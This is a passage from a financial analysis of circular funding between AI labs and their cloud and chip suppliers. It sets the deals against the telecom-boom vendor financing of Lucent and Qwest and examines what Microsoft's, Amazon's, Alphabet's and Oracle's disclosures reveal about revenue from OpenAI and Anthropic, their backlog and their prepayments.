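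| Seller's finances | Operations used up cash | Global Crossing had heavy debts | Advertising was slowing | Strong at Nvidia, tighter at Oracle |
| Customer's income | Low at many start-ups | Under pressure as prices fell | Varied | High, but far below its commitments |
| Other uses for the equipment | Few while carriers were cutting spending | None for much of the capacity | Not applicable | Other customers, while demand lasts |

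Noah Smith defends the AI deals by likening them to car loans. This is a good response to comparisons with the swaps and round trips, because the labs use the computing they rent, whereas much of the capacity that Qwest bought sat idle. The nearest current equivalent to a swap is Nvidia's agreement to rent back computing from CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips. The agreement is ordinary trade if Nvidia needs the capacity, but looks more like one of Qwest's purchases if it doesn't.

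Lucent is a harder case for the defenders because most of its trouble did not involve fraud. It sold working equipment to real customers and disclosed the loans. But the customers depended on investors for money, and when investors stopped funding them, Lucent lost both the money it had lent them and their orders. James Kisner was describing this danger when he called Nvidia "double exposed". In June 2000 Lucent's promised loans and guarantees came to $8.7 billion, equal to its revenue for the quarter. Nvidia's possible guarantees of $118 billion are also about equal to one quarter's revenue, not counting its shareholdings.

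The best reply to comparisons with these past cases is that today's suppliers can survive much larger losses. Lucent had only $710 million of cash in June 2000. Early the next year it had to arrange $6.5 billion of new financing, which analysts thought might save it from a junk credit rating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*. Nvidia, by contrast, could afford to spend $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months. The argument is weaker for Oracle, which has to pay for its chips up front.

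The customers are stronger as well. OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September 2026, more than Lucent's sales in its 2000 financial year. But OpenAI has promised Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon $688 billion, about fourteen times that amount. Its revenue makes a sudden collapse less likely than Winstar's was, but doesn't show that it can pay for everything it has ordered.

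Buying shares in a customer instead of lending to it changes who bears the loss and when. Winstar could default on its loan from Lucent, and Lucent then had to write it off. A lab does not have to repay money it received for shares, so the supplier's investment cannot push it into bankruptcy. If the lab fails, the supplier may still lose the whole amount, with no loan to reclaim.

A cloud firm can also rent a failed lab's servers to someone else. Carriers could resell their capacity too, until too many of them tried at once. Technical progress added to the surplus. By 1999 each strand of Qwest's fibre could carry 256 times as much as when Qwest installed it, and the price of spare capacity fell sharply. A new generation of chips could similarly lower the price of renting old servers. Being able to rent servers to other customers therefore protects a cloud firm well if one lab fails, but much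 less if demand for AI computing falls everywhere.

On balance, the telecom boom helps little in judging whether today's AI revenue is genuine, but it is a better guide to how quickly that revenue could disappear.

### Warning signs

Analysts often check whether unpaid bills are growing faster than sales, because a seller can record revenue long before a struggling customer pays. This test would not have flagged Lucent, whose receivables grew by 8.6 per cent in the 2000 financial year while its revenue grew by 11 per cent, according to Redfield's calculations. The average time customers took to pay, which rose by 13 days to 102, was more revealing. Lucent attributed the increase to sales abroad and in new markets, where customers expected longer to pay. It was also trying to sell its customer loans to banks and other investors, which can make a seller's accounts look healthy even when its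 customers are in financial trouble.

Watching for growth in customer loans would not have given a clear warning either. Between September 1999 and September 2000, the loans Lucent had promised fell from $7.1 billion to $6.7 billion, and the amount it had lent fell from $1.6 billion to $1.3 billion, but its promised guarantees more than tripled to $1.4 billion. The size of the promises mattered more than their growth because customers could still draw on them as their finances worsened.

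Weak operating cash flow is a better warning sign, as long as the analyst also checks what the company bought from its customers. Lucent's operations were using up cash while it reported a profit. Global Crossing's operations seemed to produce plenty of cash, and only its matching purchases from customers, recorded elsewhere in the accounts, showed otherwise. Global Crossing also relied on a measure it had invented, which was another reason for caution.

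A rush of matching deals at the end of a quarter is strong evidence of trouble, but outsiders rarely see the dates of the deals. The SEC learned about the deals Qwest made in the last three days of a quarter from records that shareholders did not have. But shareholders could have noticed that Qwest's revenue exactly matched forecasts two quarters in a row.

Some of these signs would not appear in the AI deals. A supplier that buys shares in a lab does not record a customer loan, and if the lab uses the money to pay its bills on time, the supplier's receivables stay low. The older test of checking receivables still applies to Microsoft, for example, which has $6.0 billion of unpaid bills from OpenAI.

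This evidence comes from six companies in a single boom, and their cases were not independent. Qwest and Global Crossing swapped capacity with each other, and AOL and Homestore took part in the same chain of transactions. The six are also famous because they went wrong. To know how often these signs give a false alarm, an analyst would need to count the companies that lent heavily to customers, or bought from them, and came to no harm.

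## Segment reports and sales to related parties

Two standards in the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), the rulebook for US company accounts, can require a public company to publish how much it sells to a single customer. ASC 280, on segments, applies when the customer accounts for a large part of the company's revenue. ASC 850, on related parties, applies when the company can influence the customer, for example through a large enough stake. Of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, only Microsoft has published its sales to an AI lab, and it did so under ASC 850.

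### The 10 per cent rule

A segment is a part of a business whose results the top manager, usually the chief executive, reviews regularly. The company publishes each segment's revenue and profit, so outsiders see the same divisions its managers use. Microsoft had three segments in the year to June 2026, and none of them was for AI. Intelligent Cloud includes Azure, where OpenAI rents its computing, but also Windows Server licences and technical support. Microsoft often quotes a total called "Microsoft Cloud", which spans segments and combines Azure with business subscriptions to Microsoft 365, most of LinkedIn and some other software. Since its 2025 financial year, Microsoft has also had to report each segment's main costs, but that change added no information about customers.

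Under ASC 280, if one customer brings in 10 per cent or more of a company's revenue, the company must disclose the amount and say which segments made the sales. It does not have to name the customer.

The 10 per cent threshold applies to the revenue of the whole company, so a customer can account for a large share of one segment's revenue without reaching it. Microsoft's threshold for the year to June 2026 was $33.2 billion, equal to 24 per cent of Intelligent Cloud's revenue. The company stated that no customer had exceeded 10 per cent of its total revenue in any of the past three years.

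Companies can also redraw their segments. In *FY27 Q1*, its results for the September 2026 quarter, Microsoft divided its revenue into "Agents and Infra" ($76.8 billion) and "Devices and Consumer" ($15.5 billion). The announcement has no figure for Intelligent Cloud, the segment that many estimates of OpenAI's importance use. Reporting a customer within a larger segment also makes that customer's share of the segment's revenue look smaller.

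### When a minority stake counts

Two companies are related parties if one controls the other or can significantly influence it. Control usually means holding more than half of the votes. Accountants generally presume that an investor has significant influence if it holds at least 20 per cent of the votes and does not if it holds less, but other evidence, such as a seat on the board, can overturn either presumption. An investor with significant influence normally uses the equity method and records its share of the other company's profits and losses. The Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft's OpenAI math is still a black box* gives 20 to 50 per cent as the typical stake for this method.

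A company that an investor accounts for under the equity method is a related party of the investor. The investor must describe its material dealings with that company, give the amounts and say what each side owes the other.

The test therefore depends on the investor's share of the company, not on how much it invested. Microsoft has paid OpenAI $11.9 billion and owns about 25 per cent of it, because it invested early. Amazon has paid more than four times as much for a much smaller share. According to the newsletter Deep Quarry, Microsoft's stake, then 27 per cent, was estimated in late 2025 to be worth $135 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for OpenAI. Even at that valuation, $50 billion would have bought Amazon only 10 per cent. Some of Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, which makes it even harder to argue that they give Amazon influence.

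Microsoft did not immediately publish its sales to OpenAI when it began using the equity method for the company. In its annual report for the year to June 2025, Microsoft said it used that method, but under "Related Party Transactions" it described only an agreement with Inflection AI, a start-up that one of Microsoft's directors had co-founded. Weil of the *Wall Street Journal* called the lack of basic details "baffling" and argued that OpenAI was by definition a related party, according to Thurrott's *WSJ*.

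MZ, the former Azure salesperson, thinks OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 obliged Microsoft to publish the figure. That can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft already used the equity method before the recapitalisation, and the passage on OpenAI in its quarterly report for March 2026 still gave no sales figure. The amount appeared in the annual report in July.

Even then Microsoft gave only one year's sales. ASC 850 calls for amounts for every period covered by the income statement, which in Microsoft's annual report means three years. Most of the argument about growth depends on the missing earlier amounts. The note does not explain why they are missing, but Microsoft may have judged them immaterial.

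Microsoft's duty to disclose could also lapse. Its stake fell from about 27 per cent in March 2026 to about 25 per cent in June as OpenAI raised money from others. If the stake fell below 20 per cent, Microsoft might be able to argue that it no longer had significant influence over OpenAI. Of the two rules, only the 10 per cent rule could then still require a figure.

### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

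Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, an audited figure.

| Microsoft's revenue, year to June 2026 | Amount | OpenAI's $24.1bn as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $331.8bn | 7.3% |
| Microsoft Cloud | $214.4bn | 11.2% |
| Intelligent Cloud | $137.8bn | 17.5% |

The last two percentages assume that all of the OpenAI money falls within those totals. Microsoft does not say where it records it.

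The $24.1 billion includes both payments for computing and payments under a revenue-sharing agreement, which gives Microsoft a cut of OpenAI's sales. In a joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI said the agreement had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so Microsoft can earn money when OpenAI sells through a rival. The revenue-sharing payments rise and fall with what OpenAI's users spend, which makes them better evidence of demand than rent for servers that OpenAI uses to train new models.

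Microsoft does not publish the split. The Decoder reports that leaked documents put the revenue-sharing payments at $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first nine months of 2025, though these figures are not officially confirmed. They are reportedly net of the AI revenue that Microsoft passes to OpenAI. MZ guesses that the payments had grown to a few billion dollars by fiscal 2026. If so, OpenAI still spent around $20 billion on computing and other services.

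OpenAI's audited accounts provide a check from the buyer's side. They show that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in calendar 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. OpenAI classed $10.6 billion of this as research and development, $6.1 billion as the cost of serving customers, and the rest as sales and marketing. About three-fifths of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI that year therefore came from spending on future products, which depends more on investors' willingness to keep funding OpenAI than on current users.

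OpenAI's spending has kept rising and brought Microsoft $10 billion in the September 2026 quarter, two-thirds more than in the average quarter of the previous financial year. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) takes the $10 billion figure from Microsoft's unaudited quarterly report. The amount was about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue of $92.3 billion and 16 per cent of Microsoft Cloud's $63.9 billion. Microsoft earned less from each of three other businesses: Xbox, search and advertising, and Windows licences and Surface devices. If OpenAI stays above 10 per cent of total revenue for the full year to June 2027, Microsoft will also have to report it as a major customer under ASC 280.

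The $6.0 billion that OpenAI owed Microsoft at the end of June 2026 equals 91 days of Microsoft's average sales to it, while Microsoft generally gives customers 30 to 60 days to pay. But those sales were growing, so the unpaid bills probably came from a larger than average quarter. If OpenAI's purchases in the June quarter were between the year's quarterly average of $6.0 billion and the September quarter's $10 billion, it owed 55 to 91 days' worth. That is slow for a Microsoft customer, or at best close to the 60-day limit. Microsoft did not publish the previous year's balance, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has started paying later.

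### How much could be Microsoft's own money

Microsoft's funding of OpenAI divided by OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft gives the maximum share of those purchases that could be direct recycling. That maximum depends almost entirely on which years of funding the analyst counts.

Counting everything Microsoft has ever paid OpenAI gives a maximum share of 11.9 ÷ 24.1, or 49 per cent. The true share would be that high only if OpenAI had saved all the money Microsoft had paid it since first investing in 2019 until July 2025, and then spent all of it with Microsoft within a year.

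The alternative is to count only what Microsoft paid OpenAI during the year. This requires the total paid by June 2025, but Microsoft's annual report gave only its full commitment of $13 billion. The nearest figure is $11.6 billion at the end of September 2025, in a quarterly report that Deep Quarry quotes. The total reached $11.7 billion in December, according to Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026 January 2026* (2026), then $11.8 billion in March and $11.9 billion in June. Microsoft was therefore paying about $0.1 billion a quarter. If it paid the same amount between July and September 2025, its funding for the year was $0.4 billion and the ceiling is 1.7 per cent. The ceiling would reach 10 per cent only if Microsoft had paid more than $2 billion in those three months.

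The low figure is probably much closer to the truth. MZ estimates that OpenAI spent $10 billion to $15 billion with Microsoft in the year to June 2025. Microsoft had invested about that much in OpenAI by then, so OpenAI could easily have spent all of Microsoft's money before the 2026 financial year began. Comparing all the funding with both years' purchases gives a ceiling of 30 to 35 per cent, and including earlier purchases would lower it further.

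Muppidi and Holmes, of The Information, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They estimate that Microsoft's new revenue from services related to OpenAI's technology is more than twice its investment, but this total isn't limited to what OpenAI itself pays.

Microsoft has $1.1 billion left to pay under the existing agreement, so little more money can be directly recycled. That amount would cover about ten days of OpenAI's spending at the September quarter's rate.

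But Microsoft's help to OpenAI goes well beyond its shareholding. *The AI Demand Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) reports a Microsoft executive's testimony that the relationship had cost the company more than $100 billion, including both its investment and the infrastructure it built. OpenAI never received the infrastructure money, so it could not return it as revenue, but without that spending it could not have bought as much computing from Microsoft. The unpaid $6.0 billion is also a kind of short-term credit, equal to half of Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI.

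The ceiling also leaves out money from Microsoft's own suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft and committed $30 billion to OpenAI in 2026, which is more than OpenAI's entire bill from Microsoft for the year. Including that money, assuming Nvidia paid in time, would raise the ceiling above 100 per cent, so it would no longer exclude any possible share. Microsoft's accounts therefore show that little of the year's revenue was Microsoft's own money coming back, but not how much of it came from Nvidia.

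### OpenAI's share of growth

Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for the "vast majority" of recent cloud growth. The most quoted figure for Microsoft is that OpenAI supplied 69 per cent of Intelligent Cloud's growth.

MZ showed that this figure comes from counting OpenAI's whole $17.2 billion bill for calendar 2025 as new revenue. By MZ's reconstruction from quarterly filings, Intelligent Cloud's revenue rose by $24.8 billion that year, from $95.6 billion to $120.4 billion, and $17.2 billion is 69 per cent of that increase.

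But OpenAI was already a customer in 2024. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reports leaked figures for the first quarter of that year of $546.8 million for inference (running models for users) and $77.3 million in revenue sharing. Together they come to about $2.5 billion at an annual rate, excluding training. MZ puts the total for 2024 at $6 billion to $13 billion. Subtracting that total from the 2025 bill reduces OpenAI's share of the growth to between 17 and 45 per cent.

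The annual report allows a firmer test because it contains an audited figure for OpenAI's purchases in the year to June 2026. Only the previous year's figure is missing, so the table shows the result for four possible values.

| Assumed purchases, year to June 2025 | Share of Microsoft Cloud's growth ($45.5bn) | Share of Intelligent Cloud's growth ($31.5bn) | Intelligent Cloud's growth without OpenAI |
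|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 53% | 76% | 7% |
| $10bn | 31% | 45% | 18% |
| $12.3bn | 26% | 37% | 21% |
| $15bn | 20% | 29% | 25% |

The rows for $10 billion and $15 billion use the ends of MZ's estimate and give almost the same range as MZ's own, 20 to 46 per cent. The two sources of disagreement, the dollar figure and the choice of segment, matter about equally. Assuming $10 billion instead of $15 billion adds 11 points to OpenAI's share of Microsoft Cloud's growth and 16 points to its share of Intelligent Cloud's. Using Intelligent Cloud instead of Microsoft Cloud adds 9 to 14 points.

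Intelligent Cloud is a better denominator than Microsoft Cloud for a question about computing, because Microsoft Cloud includes office software that has little to do with OpenAI's purchases. Using Azure alone would probably make little difference, since the product line that contains it accounted for $31.0 billion of the segment's $31.5 billion of growth.

OpenAI's accounts also help to narrow the range for the missing year. They cover calendar 2025, and Microsoft's figure covers a year that began six months later, so both include the second half of 2025. Microsoft's figure is $6.9 billion higher, so OpenAI bought that much more in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. If its purchases grew at a constant percentage rate, they rose by about 40 per cent every six months, and the missing figure is about $12.3 billion. If they grew by a constant dollar amount, the missing figure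 is about $10.3 billion.

Microsoft recorded $10 billion of purchases in the September 2026 quarter. This is closer to the percentage pattern's prediction of about $9.0 billion than to the $8.2 billion predicted by growth by a constant dollar amount. That makes $12.3 billion a reasonable central guess, assuming the two companies record their dealings in the same way and at the same time.

On that guess, OpenAI supplied a little over a third of Intelligent Cloud's growth, and other customers supplied the rest. Without OpenAI, the segment would have grown by 21 per cent instead of 30. OpenAI's share of growth may be rising, however. Microsoft Cloud's revenue rose by nearly $15 billion in the year to the September 2026 quarter. If OpenAI spent about $4.6 billion with Microsoft in the same quarter of 2025, as the percentage pattern implies, it supplied around 37 per cent of that rise, compared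 with 26 per cent for the previous financial year.

Some of the remaining growth does not show that end customers want more AI. Zitron points out that the large cloud firms have raised prices and added AI features to existing subscriptions, which increases revenue even if customers never asked for those features. The remaining growth can also include sales to other labs. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The annual report has no figure for Microsoft's sales to Anthropic.

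### OpenAI's share of AI revenue

A different claim is that OpenAI accounts for about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue. It comes from the headline of Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. This figure measures the level of sales rather than growth and has a much smaller denominator than the 69 per cent, though people sometimes treat the two as versions of the same figure.

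Microsoft's accounts contain no total for AI revenue. People usually cite a figure from its chief executive, Satya Nadella, instead. Discussing the March 2026 quarter, he said that the AI business had passed an annual run rate of $37 billion, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). Zitron complains that Microsoft did not update the figure the following quarter.

OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 65 per cent of $37 billion, but this compares an audited total for a whole year with a short period's sales scaled up to a year. Using the same period for both would be better. If OpenAI's purchases grew at a constant percentage rate, they were running at about $26 billion a year in the March quarter, which is 70 per cent of $37 billion.

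So the claim is plausible, but nobody outside Microsoft can verify it. The company has not said which products it counts as AI, or whether it counts all of OpenAI's payments. If it left out the revenue-sharing payments, for instance, they should be subtracted from the $26 billion too, and OpenAI's share would be lower.

The claim is compatible with the much smaller percentages in the tables, because the same customer can provide 7 per cent of all Microsoft's revenue, about a third of its main cloud segment's growth and most of its AI revenue. The claimed 70 per cent share of AI revenue is the most useful of these figures for judging demand, because it can be used to estimate how much other customers spend. If it is right, all of Microsoft's other AI sales, including its Copilot assistants and the AI services that other companies buy on Azure, were running at only about $11 billion a year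 in early 2026.

### Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle

Amazon reports AWS as a segment, with its own sales, costs and operating profit. AWS had sales of $33.0 billion in the September quarter of 2025. Amazon reported growth of 39.3 per cent a year later, which implies sales of about $46 billion. Amazon does not publish how much Anthropic or OpenAI pays for AWS services.

The 10 per cent rule is unlikely to lead to disclosure of those figures soon. Amazon's sales, mostly from its shops, were $180.2 billion in the September quarter of 2025. At that rate, a lab could spend $18 billion a quarter, nearly two-fifths of AWS's revenue, before reaching the threshold.

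Analysts therefore have to infer AWS's revenue from the labs' spending. MZ estimated Anthropic's total spending on computing, then guessed how much of it goes to Amazon. An error in either step changes the result, and MZ considers its estimate for AWS the least certain of those for the three large firms. The estimate is too weak to show whether the labs drive AWS's growth.

Alphabet's cloud segment, Google Cloud, had revenue of $30.71 billion in the September 2026 quarter, including sales of Workspace, Google's office software, as well as rented computing. Alphabet does not publish its sales to Anthropic or any other AI lab. Because Alphabet's total revenue exceeds $100 billion a quarter, a single lab could account for a third of Google Cloud's current revenue without Alphabet having to report that lab as a major customer.

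The bank UBS estimates that AI labs will provide 27 per cent of Google Cloud's revenue in 2026. From this estimate, which MZ took from press coverage, MZ calculates that the labs supplied roughly 40 to 53 per cent of Google Cloud's growth over the year to June. Alphabet does not publish the labs' current or previous-year spending, so both figures in the calculation are estimates, whereas the equivalent calculation for Microsoft uses at least one audited figure.

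A harsher version of the test gives a rough idea of Google Cloud's growth without the labs. If UBS's figure of 27 per cent of segment revenue holds for the September quarter, and the labs spent nothing with Google a year earlier, they would have paid $8.3 billion, a little over half of the segment's growth. Revenue from everyone else would still have risen by 48 per cent. If the labs' share was 40 per cent, that increase would fall to 22 per cent. Spending by Google Cloud's other customers appears to be growing quickly in both cases, but the rate depends on the labs' share of revenue, which only Alphabet and the labs know.

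Oracle, whose financial year ends in May, reports even less about AI in its segments. It combines rented computing with software licences and support in one large segment, although it also publishes cloud infrastructure revenue in its results. It supplies OpenAI but is not one of its large shareholders, so ASC 850 does not obviously require it to disclose what OpenAI pays.

The 10 per cent rule should eventually matter more at Oracle than at its larger rivals. Oracle's total revenue was $57.4 billion in the year to May 2025, so a customer spending about $5.7 billion would have reached the threshold. OpenAI's $300 billion contract is more than five times that year's revenue. Once enough of the data centres are open, OpenAI will almost certainly pass 10 per cent of Oracle's revenue, and Oracle will have to publish the amount, though not the customer's name.

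## Backlog and advance payments

Cloud firms also publish their backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted to buy but not yet received. It has grown much faster than revenue. At AWS it rose from $195 billion in June 2025 to $578 billion in September 2026, according to 鲍's report on Amazon's results, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. MZ notes that investors use these totals to judge how much growth to expect and how robust it is. Much of the backlog comes from AI labs that the cloud firms and their suppliers have financed.

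### What the revenue standard requires

ASC 606, the US accounting standard on revenue, lets a company record revenue only as it delivers what it has sold. The company must also disclose its remaining performance obligations, which are the total price of everything it has contracted to deliver but has not yet delivered, and explain when it expects to record that money as revenue. Companies may give the timing as percentages for set periods or describe it in words, so the cloud firms' disclosures are hard to compare.

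A contract counts only as far as both sides can enforce it. If a customer can leave a ten-year contract after two years without a penalty, only the first two years count. Companies may also leave out contracts with an original term of a year or less, work they bill at a set rate as they perform it, and certain usage-based fees, but they must say which of these exemptions they use. The total never includes renewals the customer has not signed, or spending above the minimum the customer has promised.

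Because of these rules, the labs make up a larger share of the backlog than they will of future revenue. A hospital that rents servers month by month may be a customer for ten years without ever appearing in the backlog, while a lab's commitment to spend $100 billion over the same period is counted in full as soon as the contract takes effect.

Backlog is promised revenue, and in some cases the cloud firm hasn't yet built the data centre that the customer has agreed to use. Amazon's two largest AI contracts also include "contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips", so part of the money may depend on whether those chips perform as well as Amazon promised.

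MZ describes how Microsoft's sales staff arranged large contracts with ordinary companies. They looked for a customer that already used a lot of Azure and offered it discounts and engineering help if it would also commit to using Azure for its planned projects. The discount depended on the total commitment, so the customer signed for as much as its board would approve. Most of the planned use came in the later years, when the forecast was hardest to disprove. If the customer used less than it had promised, Microsoft could bill it for the difference at the end of the contract, but both sides expected to bargain over the shortfall in the next one.

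This is one person's account of ordinary corporate deals. Contracts with labs may be stricter, because a cloud firm that builds a data centre for one customer has more to lose if that customer breaks its commitment than a firm that has only given a discount.

### The latest figures

Microsoft's commercial backlog, which excludes consumers, was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, according to its *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The table gives Alphabet's figure for June and Oracle's for November 2025, so Oracle's may have changed a good deal since. None of these figures is audited, and the labs' shares are estimates.

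| Company | Backlog | Expected timing | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (commercial) | $677bn, September 2026 | About 30% within 12 months; average duration 2.3 years | OpenAI about 41% in June |
| Amazon (AWS) | $578bn, September 2026 | Average remaining contract life 6.4 years in June | OpenAI and Anthropic about half in June |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | $513.9bn, June 2026 | Just over half within 24 months | Not published |
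| Oracle | $523bn, November 2025 | Mostly beyond 12 months, judging by its annual revenue | OpenAI up to 57% |

A rise in backlog may add very little to the next year's revenue. Microsoft's backlog rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. OpenAI had just promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In the same quarter, the share of the backlog that Microsoft expected to record as revenue within a year fell from 40 to 25 per cent, MZ found. The amount expected within a year therefore stayed at about $157 billion.

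By September 2026, the part of Microsoft's backlog due within a year had risen to about $203 billion. Microsoft said this part had grown by 29 per cent in a year, while the part due later had grown by 98 per cent. Microsoft Cloud's revenue grew by 30 per cent over the same period, so the near-term backlog was growing no faster than cloud revenue.

Google expects to deliver its backlog sooner. Alphabet's forecast implies that contracts already signed would bring in about $130 billion a year over the next 24 months. That is 30 per cent more than Google Cloud's annualised revenue of $99 billion in the June quarter, which MZ used for comparison. By the September quarter, annualised revenue had risen to $123 billion, which reduced the gap to about 6 per cent.

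Part of the growth in Alphabet's reported backlog comes from a change in definition. In the first quarter of 2026, the company began including contracts with an original term of a year or less, without disclosing how much they added. Comparisons with 2025 therefore overstate the growth by an unknown amount. Such contracts cover at most a year of sales, so even if they had covered all of the $99 billion a year that Google Cloud was then earning, they would have made up less than a fifth of the June backlog.

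### The labs' share

techstock01, in *Microsoft*, reports that the company's backlog grew by 25 per cent in the year to June 2026 without OpenAI, compared with 84 per cent in all. This is enough to work out a minimum for OpenAI's share. If OpenAI had promised nothing by June 2025, the other customers' backlog rose from $368 billion to $460 billion, which leaves $218 billion for OpenAI, or 32 per cent of the June 2026 total. Any earlier commitments would make its share higher.

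Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of the company's backlog in December 2025, or $281 billion. The total backlog hardly changed in the next quarter, and all of the growth in the June quarter came from customers other than the leading labs, according to techstock01. If OpenAI's share stayed at $281 billion, it was 41 per cent of the backlog in June. OpenAI provided only 11 per cent of Microsoft Cloud's revenue in the financial year to June, so Microsoft's future sales depend on OpenAI much more than its past sales did.

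The 25 per cent growth excluding OpenAI still includes Anthropic's $30 billion commitment to Azure. If that whole commitment was still in the backlog in June, the backlog from all other customers had grown by about 16 per cent, which is respectable but less than a fifth of the headline rate.

For Amazon, the labs' announced commitments provide a rougher estimate. *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a backlog of $496 billion for June. OpenAI's $138 billion and Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion together equal half of that backlog and about four-fifths of its increase over the previous year. Without them, the backlog would have grown by 27 per cent instead of 154. These calculations assume that the labs had not yet used any of the services and had no older commitments, so growth from other customers was probably somewhat higher.

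The date a contract is signed can also distort comparisons between quarters. According to Belcourt, a machine-written summary of Amazon's results, AWS's backlog of $364 billion in March 2026 left out a new Anthropic contract worth more than $100 billion. That contract would therefore explain most of the $132 billion increase in the following quarter.

The most recent additions are harder to attribute to particular customers. AWS added another $82 billion to its backlog between June and September, and outsiders can't tell from the total whether an AI lab signed for it. Microsoft mentioned a large Azure commitment in the September quarter without naming the customer. Its backlog fell by $1 billion and would have fallen further without that contract.

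Alphabet does not publish any lab's share. According to MZ, the forecast depends on a single unnamed customer. Anthropic is the obvious candidate because it has agreed to use Google's chips.

Oracle probably depends more on a single lab than the others do. If OpenAI had used none of its $300 billion contract by November 2025, the contract would have made up 57 per cent of Oracle's backlog at that time.

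### How long Amazon's new contracts last

Amazon publishes the average remaining life of its AWS contracts alongside the backlog. The average stayed close to four years throughout 2024 and 2025, then rose to 5.5 years in March 2026 and 6.4 in June. MZ used these averages to estimate the remaining life of the contracts Amazon had added.

Multiplying each backlog by its average life gives 195 × 4.0 = 780 for June 2025 and 496 × 6.4 = 3,174 for June 2026. Dividing the difference of 2,394 by the $301 billion of added backlog gives 7.95 years.

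This calculation treats the old contracts as unchanged for a year, although customers used some of the services and the remaining contracts came closer to their end dates. It also assumes that Amazon weights the average by contract value and did not change its method. The next table shows how much the result changes. The rounding range is a separate calculation, and the other figures are MZ's.

| Assumption | Implied life of the added contracts |
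|---|---|
| Old contracts unchanged | 7.95 years |
| Same, allowing for rounding in Amazon's averages | 7.8 to 8.1 years |
| Old contracts down to $155bn, with 3.2 years left | 7.85 years |
| Customers used half of the old contracts | About 7.0 years |

So the new contracts are much longer than the old ones under any of these assumptions. MZ also concludes that the labs will do most of their buying near the end of their contracts. If a customer spends evenly over ten years, the average dollar arrives after five years. For the average to be nearly eight years, spending would have to grow by about 61 per cent a year, and the first year would bring in only half a per cent of the total.

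That conclusion does not follow if Amazon's measure is, as its name suggests, the time left until a contract ends. That time does not depend on how the customer spreads its spending. A new ten-year contract has ten years left even if the lab spends the same amount every month.

The published figures fit this simpler explanation well. Anthropic's commitment runs until April 2036, which was 9.8 years away in June. If the labs' commitments account for $248 billion of the added backlog and the other $53 billion has the old average of four years, OpenAI's contract would need about eight years left to produce Amazon's average. That length would not be unusual, since by MZ's own account Microsoft's staff routinely signed contracts for five to ten years.

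The steep growth path would also give an oddly low first-year figure for Anthropic of about $0.6 billion (half a per cent of $110 billion), while Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for a single data centre elsewhere. However, MZ warns against treating the 61 per cent as a precise estimate of Anthropic's spending.

Spending will probably still rise over the life of these contracts, because Amazon has to build much of the capacity first, but it is unclear how steeply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, 鲍 reports. Jassy has an interest in sounding optimistic, but his forecast would be hard to meet if most of the lab money arrived in the 2030s.

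### Money paid in advance

When a customer pays before receiving a service, the seller records the payment as unearned revenue. This is a liability, because the seller still owes the service. If labs were paying for their large contracts up front, unearned revenue would rise along with the backlog.

Amazon's unearned revenue fell slightly between December 2025 and June 2026, to $24.9 billion, although AWS's backlog doubled in those six months. The balance covers the whole company and includes prepaid Prime memberships, but even if all of it came from AWS customers, it would equal only 5 per cent of the backlog. If OpenAI and Anthropic had prepaid 5 per cent of their commitments, they would have added about $12 billion to the balance.

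Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment had $14.9 billion of unearned revenue in June, 6.6 per cent more than a year earlier, while the commercial backlog had grown by 84 per cent. MZ calculates that there was $45 of backlog for every dollar of unearned revenue. But this compares a backlog that includes Office subscriptions with the prepayments of a single segment that does not sell Office. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q2* lists $51.4 billion of short-term unearned revenue for the whole company in December 2025, which makes the company-wide ratio about 12 to 1.

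That $51.4 billion was a fifth less than the June 2025 figure, even though the backlog grew by 70 per cent over the same period. The fall is at least partly seasonal. Many companies pay for a year of Microsoft's software around June, so the balance normally shrinks over the following months as Microsoft delivers it.

Low prepayment is weak evidence of circular spending, because cloud customers rarely prepay. They commit to a total amount and then pay for what they use. The exceptions MZ saw were mostly small deals at the end of a budget year, when a customer wanted a slightly larger discount. A bank moving its records to Azure would produce the same gap between backlog and unearned revenue as an AI lab funded by a supplier.

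Nor would a large prepayment prove that the demand was independent, because a lab could make it with the cloud firm's own investment.

If the lab doesn't pay in advance, the cloud firm bears the cost of a new data centre until the lab starts paying. Microsoft waits even longer for its money, as OpenAI's unpaid bills show.

### "Potential renegotiation of commitments"

In its report for the December 2025 quarter, Microsoft warned that its backlog estimate could involve significant judgements, including "identifying and assessing variable consideration and potential renegotiation of commitments". The previous quarter's report had no similar warning, according to MZ. In the same note as the warning, Microsoft published the average duration of its backlog for the first time.

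MZ takes the new wording as a sign that the commitments are less firm than the total implies. Microsoft introduced it in the quarter when OpenAI's $250 billion commitment entered the backlog, so OpenAI was probably the reason. Amazon and Alphabet changed their wording at about the same time. Amazon now says it may record revenue "beyond the original contractual duration and commitment", and Alphabet added contract length to the factors that affect the timing of revenue.

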